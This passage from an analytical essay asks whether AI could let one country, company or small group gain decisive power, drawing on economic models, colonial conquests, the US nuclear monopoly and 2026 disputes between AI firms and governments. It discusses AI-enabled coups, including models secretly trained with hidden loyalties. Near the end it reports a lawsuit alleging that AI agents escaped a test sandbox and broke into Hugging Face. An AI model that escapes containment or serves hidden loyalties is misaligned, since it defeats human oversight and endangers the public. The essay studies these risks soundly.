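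By the end, Davidson still thought a single company was unlikely to outgrow all the others, though he found it more plausible than before. The remaining disagreement is fairly narrow. Davidson's view of copying looks right if the leader sells its best AI abroad or followers soon have something similar, while Kokotajlo's looks right if the leader keeps its best AI to itself and industry starts doubling every month or two. No evidence so far shows industry doubling nearly that fast.

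### The first Great Divergence and a possible second

Historians use the term Great Divergence for the gap that opened between industrial countries and the rest of the world. According to the economics blog ChatGDP, income per head in Britain was roughly five times Mali's in 1800 and is roughly 25 times Mali's today. The figure for 1800 is a guess based on West Africa as a whole, but the gap has clearly grown.

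This is better evidence for a group of countries outgrowing the others than for a single country doing so. Britain industrialised first, yet its share of world output was only 8% in 1900. Germany and the United States copied its methods and caught up, while Mali and many others did not. The gap can also narrow, as it did over the last 25 years, when many developing countries grew faster than rich ones.

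A 2026 post on ChatGDP models what could happen to poor countries after AGI. In the model, machines do a share $f$ of all tasks and people do the rest:

$$Y = \left(\frac{K}{f}\right)^{f}\left(\frac{L}{1-f}\right)^{1-f}$$

Here $K$ is capital and $L$ is labour. In the leading countries, which include China, $f$ rises along an S-shaped curve for 15 years until machines do everything and the economy grows by 18% a year. Poor countries follow the same curve ten years later.

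Poor countries adopt machines later largely because their wages are lower. A robot that costs $50,000 a year saves money if it replaces an American worker who earns $65,000, but not a worker in Malawi who earns $2,000. If machines must be ten times cheaper to compete with workers in a poor country than in a rich one, and their cost halves every three years, the poor country adopts them about ten years later. Poor countries also pay higher interest and often lack reliable electricity.

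After 25 years, average income in the developing world is about a fifth of what it would have been without the delay. This is roughly the effect of missing ten years of growth at 18%. Developing countries still become much richer than they are now, and eventually they grow as fast as the leaders. But they don't close the gap unless they later grow faster than the leaders.

The economist Rasmus Andersen objected that the model is too optimistic about follower countries, because its curve always reaches full adoption, while many countries have still not fully adopted electricity. He added that the countries that did catch up mostly started with low-wage manufacturing, which robots could take over. The author agreed that the fixed delay was probably too optimistic. Much of this depends on robots that can do most physical work, and the author accepts that without them poor countries could specialise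 in such work and do far better.

In January 2026 the White House's Council of Economic Advisers asked in *Artificial Intelligence and the Great Divergence* whether AI would cause a second Great Divergence. The White House's *The Revolution of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a chapter of the president's annual economic report, repeated the question in April. The January paper reports that American companies attracted $109 billion of private AI investment in 2024, compared with $9 billion in China. But it also cites a Microsoft finding that seven countries had models among the world's top 200, and that the last of them, Israel, was only 11 months behind the United States. Low-income countries accounted for less than 1% of AI use in 2024. These figures fit a divergence between a group of adopters and everyone else better than they fit one country leaving all the others behind.

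The paper also collects estimates of how much AI will add to output, most of them over about ten years. They range from about 1% to 45%, apart from one for AI that can do every human task. Even if the United States gained 45% and no other country gained anything, its share of world output would rise only from 25% to about 33%. To reach half, it would have to triple its output while output elsewhere stayed the same. Only something like AGI could do that within a few decades, and the council left AGI outside the scope of its paper.

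## When better weapons bring conquest and when they do not

A country with a small share of world output can conquer others if its weapons are good enough. In the year 900, western Europe was poor and violent compared with southern China or the Muslim Middle East. By 1914, Europeans ruled or had once ruled 84% of the world's land. Industrial weapons help explain the conquests after 1800, but the figure was already about 35% in that year, when industry had barely spread beyond Britain. The economic historian Philip Hoffman, in *Why Did Europe Conquer the World?* (2015), looks for the explanation in how European rulers fought and paid for their wars.

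### How war made weapons cheaper

Gunpowder came from China, and armies all over Eurasia learned to use it well. In the article *Why Was It Europeans Who Conquered the World?*, Hoffman argues that competition between states, the reason historians have often given, can't alone explain why Europe pulled ahead. Eighteenth-century India also had rival states and constant war, yet most of the new weapons and tactics there came from Europe.

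Hoffman compares European war to a sporting tournament, in which people make enormous efforts for a chance at a prize. In his model, two rulers decide whether to fight over a prize worth $P$, such as territory, trade or glory. A ruler who fights pays a fixed cost $b$ to set up an army and a tax system. He then chooses how much to spend, $z_i$, and each unit costs him $c_i$ in political trouble, such as tax revolts. His chance of winning is his share of the total spending, so he expects to gain

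$$P\,\frac{z_i}{z_1+z_2} - c_i z_i - b$$

If ruler 2 has the higher political cost, he fights only if

$$P \ge b\left(1+\frac{c_2}{c_1}\right)^2$$

When both fight, they spend a total of $P/(c_1+c_2)$. With a prize of 100 and a fixed cost of 10, for example, the model gives these results:

| | Political costs | Smallest prize worth a war | Total spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both rulers tax easily | 1 and 1 | 40 | 50 |
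| Both rulers tax with difficulty | 5 and 5 | 40 | 10 |
| One ruler taxes much more easily | 1 and 3 | 160 | 0 |

Hoffman thinks western Europe was like the first row and India was like the second, because India had many wars but spent too little on them. In the third row, the weaker ruler would win only a quarter of the time, so he stays out and nobody spends anything on fighting. East Asia was often like this, because China was so much larger than its neighbours.

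Spending matters because most improvements in weapons before 1800 came from practice. Hoffman treats each unit of spending as a chance to find an improvement. Both sides can use the best improvement from one war in the next. An old technology has few large improvements left to find. Weapons therefore keep improving only if rulers fight often, spend heavily, use a new technology and can copy improvements, even from their enemies.

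China was at war in 56% of the years from 1500 to 1799, about as often as France. Excluding its wars against nomads, the figure is 3%. Guns were of little use against horsemen on the open steppe, so China put much of its effort into mounted archers, a technology more than two thousand years old. Its central government also raised far less money per person, about 7 grams of silver in 1776, compared with 61 in France and 180 in England.

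If practice was improving European weapons, their prices should have fallen relative to those of similar goods. Between 1556 and 1706, the price of an English pistol, measured in spades, fell by about five-sixths. Hoffman estimates that productivity in making weapons typically grew by 0.6% a year when he compares their prices with the cost of labour and materials, and by 1.1% when he compares them with the prices of spades and nails. In most preindustrial industries, productivity grew by 0.1% a year or less. Soldiers improved too. The average French infantryman, counting pikemen who had no gun, fired one successful shot every five minutes in 1600 and two a minute in 1750.

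This is good evidence that European weapons improved, although French muskets hardly got cheaper. The comparison with spades also makes a general advance in metalworking a less likely cause. But the lead must have built up slowly. At 0.6% a year, productivity grows only about 35% in fifty years, though it grows sixfold in three centuries. Hoffman thinks that China, Japan and the Ottomans did not clearly fall behind until the late seventeenth century, and the most famous European conquests happened long before that.

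### Cortés, Pizarro and Albuquerque

Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 men, 13 horses and a few cannon. Francisco Pizarro entered the Inca empire in 1532 with 167 men. Afonso de Albuquerque, who commanded the Portuguese in the Indian Ocean, usually had about a thousand men. In *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as precedents for takeover*, Kokotajlo (2020) uses these three conquests to argue that a small group can take over a large region without being stronger than everyone else combined. If he is right, Christiano's requirement that a project outproduce the rest of the world is too strict.

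The table combines Hoffman's figures with Kokotajlo's estimate of the Aztec army.

| | Europeans | Local allies | Opponents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malacca, 1511 | about 1,000 | a few hundred | nearly 20 times as many |
| Tenochtitlan, 1521 | 904 | about 75,000 | 80,000 to 300,000 |
| Capture of the Inca emperor, 1532 | 167 | none | 5,000 to 6,000 |
| Defence of Cuzco, 1536–37 | 190 | some | over 100,000 |

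Cortés first entered Tenochtitlan, the Aztec capital, as a guest and took the emperor hostage. The Aztecs drove him out in 1520, inflicting heavy losses. The city stood on an island in a lake, so he had thirteen small warships built some fifty miles away, and porters carried them to the lake in pieces. The ships cut off the city's food and protected his men on the causeways, but the siege took three months. Pizarro also seized an emperor, Atahualpa, who had come to meet him. He collected a ransom of 13 tons of silver and over 6 tons of gold, then had him killed.

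Albuquerque's opponents had guns, and in several battles they had more cannon than he did. But the Portuguese had better ships, and at Malacca their pikemen turned back war elephants. The fortress they then built there held out in 1568 against a force ten times the size of its garrison. Albuquerque wanted ports that controlled trade, and did not try to conquer the large empires inland. He failed to take Aden, at the mouth of the Red Sea, in 1513 and secured Hormuz only in 1515, though Kokotajlo says the plan was complete by 1513.

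The timing of the smallpox epidemic is partial evidence against the common view that disease explains the American conquests. Smallpox reached Tenochtitlan in late 1520, after Cortés had taken one emperor hostage and found allies, and it killed many of those allies too. Hoffman adds that people from China or the Middle East would have had the same immunity, and that disease gave the Portuguese no advantage in Asia. When Matthew Barnett and other readers raised disease as an objection to Kokotajlo, he added a caveat that such takeovers might need a time of chaos, but he withdrew it after reading three long histories.

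Epidemics probably harmed the Aztec and Inca empires more by dividing the people who would have had to organise the defence than by the number they killed. Smallpox killed the new Aztec emperor and left an inexperienced successor to face the Spanish siege. Another epidemic, which may or may not have been smallpox, killed the Inca ruler and helped to start a civil war that was ending just as Pizarro arrived with 167 men. Even a tenth of the Inca army could have overwhelmed them if it had acted together.

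Local allies mattered even more in Mexico. By the figures above, more than 98% of the army that took Tenochtitlan was Native American. Many, such as the Tlaxcalans, were old enemies of the Aztecs. Some historians conclude that Spanish weapons hardly mattered. Hoffman replies that the allies had been unable to beat the Aztecs alone and joined Cortés because his men could break open the Aztec lines. This seems right, but it means the same weapons would have achieved very little in a united country.

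Kokotajlo doubts that 500 local warriors with Cortés's equipment and training could have conquered Mexico. He thinks the Spanish and Portuguese also had better strategy and diplomacy, learned from earlier conquests in the Canary Islands and along the African coast. In a later talk, *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, he describes conquest as a process of persuading people to obey, in which each victory brings new allies who help win the next battle. He says many Spaniards swapped their metal armour for Aztec cloth armour, which was more comfortable and almost as good. Readers of the talk pointed out that the Spanish left most local rulers in place for years and used the existing tribute system.

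### What Sharman disputes

In *Empires of the Weak* (2019), the political scientist J. C. Sharman argues that Europeans had no general military superiority before the industrial age. The forces they sent overseas were small bands of adventurers or company employees, very different from the large, drilled armies that fought in Europe. In Asia and Africa, these bands usually survived by deferring to local rulers. Europeans could dominate the sea partly because the great Asian empires cared mainly about land.

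Europeans lost many of these wars. A Moroccan army destroyed a Portuguese one in 1578 and killed the Portuguese king. The Chinese commander Koxinga drove the Dutch out of Taiwan in 1662. The English East India Company fought the Mughal empire in the 1680s and had to ask the emperor for a pardon and pay a fine. Anyone who looks only at Cortés, Pizarro and Albuquerque will overestimate how often small European forces won.

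Sharman also doubts that rulers learned much from war, because big wars were rare and too many things affected who won. Hoffman's data on prices and firing rates are a fairly good answer, since they clearly show that some learning took place. But they are mostly evidence about wars inside Europe. Hoffman himself says that Pizarro's greatest advantages were horsemen with swords and lances, which armies across Eurasia had used for centuries. He counts these as part of the "gunpowder technology", along with training and administration, because he wants the term to "embrace everything that made victory more likely". Such a broad definition would let him credit technology with almost any victory.

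So the tournament model explains Europe's lead over Asia in 1750 better than it explains the conquest of Peru. By the late nineteenth century the lead was clearly large, but it still didn't guarantee conquest. At Omdurman in 1898, British and Egyptian troops with machine guns killed more than 10,000 Sudanese and lost about 50 men. Two years earlier, at Adwa, Ethiopia had defeated an Italian invasion. Its emperor, Menelik, had spent years buying modern rifles from Europeans, including the Italians, and had persuaded most of the country's regional rulers to fight for him.

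### Four years with the only atomic bombs

In 1945 the United States had a much larger technological advantage over the Soviet Union than Albuquerque had over Malacca. Yet the Soviet Union took control of most of eastern Europe, including Czechoslovakia in 1948, and the Communists won most of China, all before the first Soviet atomic bomb test on 29 August 1949.

One reason is that the United States had few bombs at first. According to figures the government later released, it had 2 at the end of 1945, 9 in 1946, 13 in 1947, 50 in 1948 and 170 in 1949. A trained team needed about two days to assemble one, and in early 1948 only about thirty aircraft could carry them.

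In May 1949 a committee of American officers under General Hubert Harmon estimated that attacking seventy Soviet cities with 133 bombs would kill about 2.7 million people and reduce Soviet industrial capacity by 30 to 40%. But they did not expect the attack to make the Soviet Union surrender, or to stop its army from advancing quickly into western Europe. This supports the earlier suggestion that the Americans never had the option of world domination.

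The monopoly didn't lead the Soviet Union to accept international control either. Under the Baruch Plan, the United States would have given up its bombs only once inspections were working. The Soviet government wanted it to destroy them first. In December 1946 the UN's atomic energy commission approved the American plan by ten votes to none, but the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, and Soviet opposition in the Security Council then blocked it. Stalin had little reason to accept permanent limits to end a monopoly that his own scientists were about to break.

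In June 1948 Stalin blocked the roads, railways and canals to the western half of Berlin. President Truman sent B-29 bombers to Britain, the type that had bombed Hiroshima, although these ones couldn't carry atomic bombs. The blockade lasted almost eleven months and ended after American and British aircraft had flown in about two million tons of food and coal. The bomb didn't stop Stalin from starting the blockade, though it may have deterred Soviet forces from shooting down the supply planes.

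An American threat to destroy Moscow over the roads to Berlin would have been hard to believe, because carrying it out would have meant killing millions of people, and probably losing western Europe, over a much smaller dispute. The United States also couldn't have governed the Soviet Union with the bomb alone. The Soviet Union faced none of the conditions that Japan did when it surrendered in 1945. By then, Japan had lost its navy and most of its trade, the Soviet Union had just declared war on it, and the United States had an army ready to occupy it.

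The Americans also misjudged how long their monopoly would last. Weeks before the first Soviet nuclear test, the CIA still thought the most likely date was mid-1953, almost four years away. A country that expects to keep its lead that long may reasonably wait to use it, and lose the lead before it acts.

### Whether nuclear threats work

The political scientists Todd Sechser and Matthew Fuhrmann studied whether nuclear weapons help countries get what they demand. They examined about 200 threats from 1918 to 2001 in which one country told another to change something, such as giving up territory, or face military force. Countries with nuclear weapons got their way about 20% of the time, compared with about 32% for countries without them. The difference doesn't show that the weapons make threats less effective, but Sechser and Fuhrmann found no sign that the weapons help, even after adjusting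 for other factors.

They argue that nuclear weapons help a country defend what it already has, but are poor tools for taking things from others. A nuclear attack would often destroy the thing being fought over, and it would turn the rest of the world against the attacker. A threat to use one is much easier to believe when the survival of the country making it is at stake.

The list leaves out cases where a small country gives way without being threatened because it knows a nuclear power is behind the request. Nuclear powers may also make threats mostly in the hardest cases. In a broader 2009 study of international crises, Kyle Beardsley and Victor Asal found that nuclear states tended to prevail over states without the bomb. So nuclear weapons may give some influence in a crisis, but neither study suggests anything close to control over other countries. Threats probably work best when the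 demand is small, as Perry's was in Japan.

### Whether AI would change armies slowly or all at once

Unlike the atomic bomb, which is a single weapon, AI could improve nearly everything an army does. In *Engines of Power*, Ding and Dafoe (2021) argue that general-purpose technologies change many parts of an army, but only after a delay. They also expect part of the military effect to come through industry, because a more productive country can make more weapons.

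The main case is electricity. In the 1890s people expected it to produce death rays, but it gave militaries searchlights, telephones, radio and better ways to aim naval guns. The US Navy could have used radio from 1899 but took about fifteen years to adopt it fully, partly because captains didn't want orders from the shore. Radar, perhaps the most important military use of electricity, came only around the Second World War, some sixty years after the first power stations. Britain had 154 military aircraft in 1914, and by 1918 electric factories were helping it make 30,000 a year.

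Ding and Dafoe also predict that armies gain most when they can draw on a large civilian industry in the new technology. Russia jammed Japanese radio signals as early as 1904, but it had few electrical engineers and imported much of its equipment. At Tannenberg in 1914, one of its two armies had only 25 telephones. The Germans listened to uncoded Russian radio messages and took about 100,000 prisoners.

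Russia was poorer than Britain in most ways, so general poverty might have been the cause. To test this, Ding and Dafoe look at submarines, which needed a much narrower set of skills, and find that Russia kept up better with those. Its best submarines were as good as foreign ones, but it had only 18, and Britain had about four times as many. The comparison gives their theory some support, but one pair of countries is too few to confirm it.

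Ding and Dafoe estimated in 2021 that if AI followed the timetable of electricity, its largest military effects might not arrive until around the 2050s, though they allowed that adoption might be getting faster. That date now looks late for uses that are mainly software, such as hacking or intelligence analysis. It is more plausible for changes in ships, aircraft and the habits of officers.

Aschenbrenner argues in *Situational Awareness* that superintelligence could fit a century of technological progress into less than a decade, and that a lead of one to three years could be decisive. His example is the Gulf War of 1991, when an American-led coalition destroyed over 3,000 Iraqi tanks and lost 31. He estimates that the coalition's technology was only twenty or thirty years ahead of Iraq's. He even thinks superintelligence could overcome nuclear deterrence by finding every submarine and mobile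 missile launcher and shooting down any remaining missiles.

Political scientist Stephen Biddle studied the same war and concluded that technology was only half the explanation. Iraqi crews had dug their tanks in badly and posted too few lookouts, which made them easy targets for the new weapons. A better-trained enemy would have lost far less. The coalition won the ground war in a hundred hours, but Saddam Hussein ruled Iraq for another twelve years.

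The disagreement with Ding and Dafoe is mostly about what causes the delay. Electricity was slow because people had to invent the things that used it, train specialists and reorganise armies around them. A superintelligence could do much of the inventing and might need fewer specialists, but it would still have to persuade admirals, test weapons and get them built. If factories could double their output only once a year, as in Davidson's estimate for the period soon after AGI, a country might design a perfect missile defence long before it had built one.

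Nuclear deterrence also sets an unusually high standard. Suppose a rival can still launch 300 warheads after a surprise attack, and a missile defence stops each one with a 99% chance, independently of the others. The chance that none gets through is

$$0.99^{300} \approx 5\%$$

and on average three cities would be hit. At 99.9%, the chance that none gets through is still only about 74%. Few governments would accept a one-in-four risk of losing a city, especially with a defence that nobody could fully test beforehand. A front-runner could therefore be far ahead in every ordinary weapon and still not have a decisive strategic advantage.

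### Threatening the front-runner's project

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue in *Superintelligence Strategy* that rival governments would sabotage any project that seemed about to give one country control over the others. They call the resulting stand-off Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. Dan Hendrycks runs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang was running the data company Scale AI when the paper came out.

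They argue that a superintelligence would endanger the rival whether or not the front-runner kept control of it, so the rival has good reason to act before the system is finished. It could begin with spying and then secretly corrupt the training data or the model. If that failed, it could openly hack a data centre's cooling or power supply, and as a last resort it could use missiles. In their view, no government should try to win outright, because every government can foresee this response.

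Hendrycks and colleagues think this stand-off already exists. They recommend that governments make it safer by agreeing on what would provoke which response, building data centres far from cities, and improving their ability to disrupt AI projects by hacking, so that nobody has to use missiles. They also compare a nation with the only superintelligence to the conquistadors facing the Aztecs. That comparison is weaker than it sounds, because the Aztecs nearly destroyed Cortés's army and most of the men who finally beat them were not Spanish.

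One objection is that AI companies are trying to become hard to sabotage. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) points out that if they succeeded, the threat would depend on missiles alone, which would be dangerously unstable. Hendrycks and colleagues answer that no project can easily hide or protect itself. A huge underground data centre would take three to five times as long to build as a normal one and could cost hundreds of billions of dollars, and rivals could sabotage it during construction. They suggest that governments agree not to try, much as the United States and the Soviet Union agreed in 1972 to limit their missile defences.

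This answer works fairly well for missiles but much less well for hacking. Hendrycks and colleagues also want AI companies to protect their models from theft by terrorists, and the same security would keep out foreign saboteurs. A government would have to ask its companies to keep criminals out while staying vulnerable to attack by China, which seems hard to arrange.

A rival may also struggle to know when to act. Jason Ross Arnold, a political scientist, argued in 2025 that a rival could miss the decisive advance or attack a harmless project by mistake. Analysts can count buildings and cooling towers in satellite images, but they can't see a better training method. Hendrycks and colleagues expect spies to find out what satellites can't show, since a single unknown flaw in office chat software or a phone might be enough to watch a company. Spies could probably learn roughly how advanced a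 project is, but they might not be able to tell whether it is a month or a year from superintelligence, and a rival that isn't sure may attack too early.

Sabotage may also bring only a delay. The Stuxnet computer virus, which Hendrycks and colleagues give as a model, destroyed about a thousand Iranian centrifuges, but Iran replaced them within about a year. A year's delay could be very useful to a saboteur that is only months behind, because it would have time to catch up. It would be much less useful to a country that is many years behind, which would have to attack repeatedly against an increasingly careful and angry opponent.

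The nuclear record suggests that a rival's threats against the front-runner in AI would be more believable than the front-runner's own threats. A rival that fears for its survival is defending itself, and Sechser and Fuhrmann found that nuclear weapons are useful for defence. But the threat works only if the rival's leaders think superintelligence would leave them helpless. If they expect AI to change armies as slowly as electricity did, they have no reason to risk a war over a data centre.

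### What separates conquest from stalemate

These cases differed widely in whether the weaker side could do great harm in return, whether people on that side helped the attacker, and whether the weaker side could get similar weapons in time.

| | Could it do great harm in return? | Did its people help the attacker? | Could it get similar weapons in time? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aztec empire, 1519–21 | No | Yes, in large numbers | No | Conquest |
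| Ethiopia, 1895–96 | Yes | Few | Yes | Italian defeat |
| Soviet Union, 1945–49 | Yes, in western Europe | Few | Yes | Stalemate |
| Iraq, 1991 | Little | Some rebelled, too late to help | No | Defeat, but no conquest |

The attacker's aims also matter. The coalition in 1991 wanted Iraq out of Kuwait and stopped when it had achieved that. Albuquerque kept Malacca partly because he didn't try to rule the countries around it.

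On the first and third points, AI powers in 2026 look more like the United States and the Soviet Union than like Spain and the Aztecs. The United States and China both have nuclear weapons, and Chinese AI models are months behind American ones. The leading country would have to use its AI to remove the nuclear threat before its rival caught up or attacked the project, which would be hard to do in a few months.

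AI could make the biggest difference to how much help a conqueror needs. Cortés needed tens of thousands of local allies to win, and the Spanish then needed Mexican nobles to collect tribute for them. A conqueror with machines that could fight, police the streets and collect taxes would need much less help from the people it conquered and from its own soldiers and officials.

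## Who holds the power inside the leading country or company

Most people in a leading country or company may get little power from its lead. In 1793 Eli Whitney built a cotton gin, a machine that separates cotton fibre from its seeds. Planters copied it and grew rich, while Whitney spent much of what he earned suing them. The invention was a disaster for the enslaved people who picked the cotton, because it made slavery far more profitable. The United States had about 700,000 enslaved people in 1790 and nearly 4 million in 1860.

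The possible winners from AI include researchers, shareholders, managers, officials and users, and some writers think the AI systems themselves could end up in charge. Users may well get most of the value. The economist William Nordhaus estimated in 2004 that American innovators had kept only about 2% of the value of their innovations since 1948, with most of the rest going to consumers. But a few dozen managers and officials can act together more easily than a billion users can.

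### How bargaining power divides the gains

Daron Acemoglu and Simon Johnson, economists at MIT, argue in their 2023 book *Power and Progress* that new technology doesn't automatically make most people better off. They write that prosperity spread only where societies moved away from arrangements that "primarily served a narrow elite" (quoted in Dawn's review of the book).

*Power and Progress* uses medieval Europe as one of its cases. According to Publishers Weekly's review of the book, farming methods and equipment improved, but lords and churchmen took the extra output and peasants gained little. Many English lords, for example, could make their tenants grind grain at the lord's mill and pay for it. In 1191 a churchman named Herbert built his own windmill near Bury St Edmunds, arguing that the wind was free to everyone. The local abbot, who profited from the existing mills, ordered his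 men to pull it down, and Herbert dismantled it before they arrived.

Early industrial workers did little better. The economic historian Robert Allen estimated that British output per worker rose by 46% between 1780 and 1840, but that real wages rose by only 12%. Wages grew much faster later in the nineteenth century. Acemoglu and Johnson say this happened because new industries such as the railways needed many more workers, and because workers gained unions and the vote.

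Both reasons matter because higher output per worker doesn't by itself raise pay. Suppose ten people make 100 shirts a day by hand, and then a machine lets one person make 200. Output per worker rises twentyfold, but the owner has no use for the other nine and little reason to pay the tenth more. If the machine instead needs ten operators, each of whom adds 20 shirts, the owner has to compete for workers. Even then, the workers may need some power of their own to get a good share. City Journal describes the book as arguing that shared prosperity requires workers who can stand up to their employers.

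In a 2023 review of Acemoglu and Johnson's book for the Washington think tank CEPR, Dean Baker objects that they treat rising inequality as the natural result of markets and technology. He points out that politics also affects who gains, since governments grant monopolies such as patents and copyrights. If he is right, a government could change who profits from AI by changing what its developers may own, without steering the research.

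The economics blog Noahpinion questions another of the book's claims, that societies need to steer innovation away from automation. The doubt is reasonable, since the spinning machines that put hand spinners out of work also helped make their great-grandchildren much richer. But the delay matters a great deal for power, because people who have little bargaining power for sixty years may have no say in laws that last long afterwards.

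### Why a ruler with AI might need fewer people

Workers, soldiers and officials all have bargaining power because they can refuse to work. In August 1991 the Soviet defence minister, the interior minister and the head of the KGB tried to take power from Mikhail Gorbachev. Between them they controlled nearly all the country's armed forces. But special forces refused to storm the Russian parliament building, and the coup collapsed in three days.

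Companies depend on cooperation too. When OpenAI's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023, more than 700 of the roughly 770 employees threatened to leave, and he was back within five days. The board had the legal authority to dismiss him, but the company needed its employees to do research. If AI had been doing most of that research, their threat would have been much weaker.

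A plot that needs fewer people is also easier to hide. Suppose each person who knows about a plot has a 2% chance of exposing it, independently of the others. If 100 people know, the chance that nobody talks is $0.98^{100}$, or about 13%. If five people know, it is about 90%.

In *AI-enabled coups*, Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) examine how a small group, or even one person, could use AI to take over a country. They consider AI that is better than the best human experts at things like strategy, hacking and designing weapons. They name leaders of AI projects, heads of state and military officials as the most likely plotters, and they think a coup could happen even in an established democracy.

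"AI-Enabled Coups" describes three risk factors. First, AI could replace the soldiers and officials who might have refused an illegal order, and the replacements might obey only the person at the top. Second, someone could secretly train an AI system to serve one person while it appeared to serve everyone. A government might then use that system throughout its army without knowing whom it served. Third, a few insiders could keep the most capable AI for themselves. This already happens in a milder form, since Anthropic's staff had Mythos Preview before the public knew of it.

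As safeguards, Davidson and colleagues want AI companies to set and enforce rules against misuse, check their models for secret loyalties, and share their best systems with several outside groups. They also want governments to set principles for their own use of AI, watch the leading projects more closely, and buy AI for critical systems from several independent suppliers. With three suppliers, a plotter would need to secretly control at least two to command most of a government's AI.

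Sharing the best systems with more groups gives rivals more places to steal them from. The safeguards also depend heavily on the people they are meant to restrain. A chief executive who plans to seize power is unlikely to order a thorough check for secret loyalties, so someone outside the company would need the power to require one.

The danger of a coup would probably grow in stages. AI can already do much of what a government office does, but a coup against an unwilling army would need either a great many robots or weapons that can defeat the army without them, so for now a plotter still needs people with guns. A human coup could also turn into an AI takeover. A reader commenting on *AI-enabled coups* noted that a plotter who replaces people with AI has to trust the AI, and can't easily use people to control it during the coup.

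### The Pentagon and Anthropic

A dispute in 2026 tested how far an AI company can refuse its own government's demands. Anthropic let the US defence department use its Claude models, but its contract terms prohibited "lethal autonomous warfare" and mass surveillance of Americans. In January Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth told his department to include the words "any lawful use" in AI contracts. On 24 February he gave Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, three days to accept such a term, and Anthropic refused.

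Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) follows the rest of the dispute through a later court opinion. On 3 March Hegseth formally declared Claude a supply chain risk, and three days later the department ordered Anthropic's products removed within 180 days. A senior official had written that Anthropic could change how the model behaved, and had cited an Anthropic executive who questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a military operation abroad. Press reports that Anthropic gave the court identified the operation as the January raid that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. The official said the episode made him doubt that the software would keep working. Anthropic suggested he had misunderstood and said it had no remote "kill switch".

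The department had acted under two different laws, so two courts heard the case. In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled against the government in August. She found that the government had wanted to make a "public example" of Anthropic for criticising it (ABC News, *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*, 2026), and she called its action "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*, 2026).

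On 25 September an appeals court in Washington ruled two to one for the government under the other law. The majority held that the law covers anyone who might change a product so that it stops doing its job, whatever their motives. Anthropic shapes Claude's behaviour each time it trains a new version, and the department couldn't be expected to use an old version forever. Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She thought Congress had meant sabotage, which doesn't include a contractor openly enforcing its own conditions. She also warned that the next supplier would likewise have to agree or risk being officially labelled a threat to national security.

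That ruling lets the Pentagon keep Claude out of defence work (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, arguing that the decision gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (quoted in Bot Mutiny, 2026, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*). The court had not answered by 20 November. Morse (2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*) expects it to agree to rehear the case, because it has overturned three major pro-executive rulings since 2018.

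So far neither side has got what it wanted. Hegseth doesn't have Claude without limits, and Anthropic has lost a customer without changing how the department uses AI. The department could give up Claude without losing much because other American companies had models nearly as good. If Claude had been two years ahead of everything else, removing it would have been a serious loss, and the government would have had a much stronger reason to take control of the company. A company trying to outgrow the world would give its government the same reason to take control.

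Anthropic's limits resemble the safeguards against coups, since mass surveillance is one of the first things a would-be dictator might want. But a contract is a weak safeguard, because the company can change its terms, the government can change suppliers, and voters don't choose the company's executives or its conditions. A law against the same uses would bind every supplier and official, but only while the courts could enforce it.

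### Who finds out first

AI companies have another advantage over governments because they usually learn first what their models can do. This reverses an older pattern, in which governments learned first. In 1973 Clifford Cocks, a mathematician at the British intelligence agency GCHQ, invented the encryption method now known as RSA. Academics invented it again in 1977, and GCHQ kept his work secret until 1997. In 2026 researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic found weaknesses in some of the encryption that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. The US government learned of the weaknesses from the companies.

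On 3 December the *New York Times* reported that the National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks other countries' codes and protects American ones, had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research. *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* (Faisal, 2026) says that any further work would go to a small team that coordinated with the agency. The companies replied on 5 December with a joint statement that announced no pause. *Anthropic and OpenAI speed up plans for new security to 2027* (Ma, 2026) reports that they had restricted access to the findings, would not publish their methods, and were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping to develop new attacks. They had also consulted the government about what to disclose and when.

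*The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) also reports that the administration asked for a pause, but says it is unclear whether every company complied. The NSA has since disputed such reports, according to *NSA says it isn't slowing AI* (Barrett, 2026). Even if the request happened as reported, it may not be a good example of power over people, because the companies already had reasons to keep dangerous findings secret. A request that required them to give up a product or a lead would be a clearer test.

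VandeHei writes that the administration has rejected or pulled back several unreleased models, and compares the arrangement to "a secret regulatory regime". The public arrangement is much looser. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that six AI companies signed a voluntary accord with President Trump on 29 September, covering internal controls, audits and oversight by their boards. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up one of its terms as "police yourselves". If VandeHei is right, the government has more control over the companies than its published rules suggest, and voters can't tell who decided what.

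California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November over an incident in July, when the company's AI agents got out of a supposedly isolated test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The complaint claims that OpenAI told investigators about more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but told the public about only 27 (Xinhua, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures*). Bonta also alleges that the company answered his subpoenas mostly with blog posts, other public material and redacted messages (Smalley, 2026, *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*). OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out over a problem every major AI company has found, and that it has published detailed reports on the incident (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered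 changes after the Hugging Face hack*).

Bonta's suit seeks $2,500 per violation from each of two defendants. The total would be $400,000 if a court counted 80 incidents, a trivial sum for OpenAI, or $5 billion if it counted a million misled users. Bonta also wants the company to give up any profits from the practices and obey court orders about how it operates, which could matter more than the fines. No court has ruled on any of this. Even the number of incidents came from OpenAI, and regulators have less power over a company when they depend on it to report its own failures.

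### Whether developers control what they build

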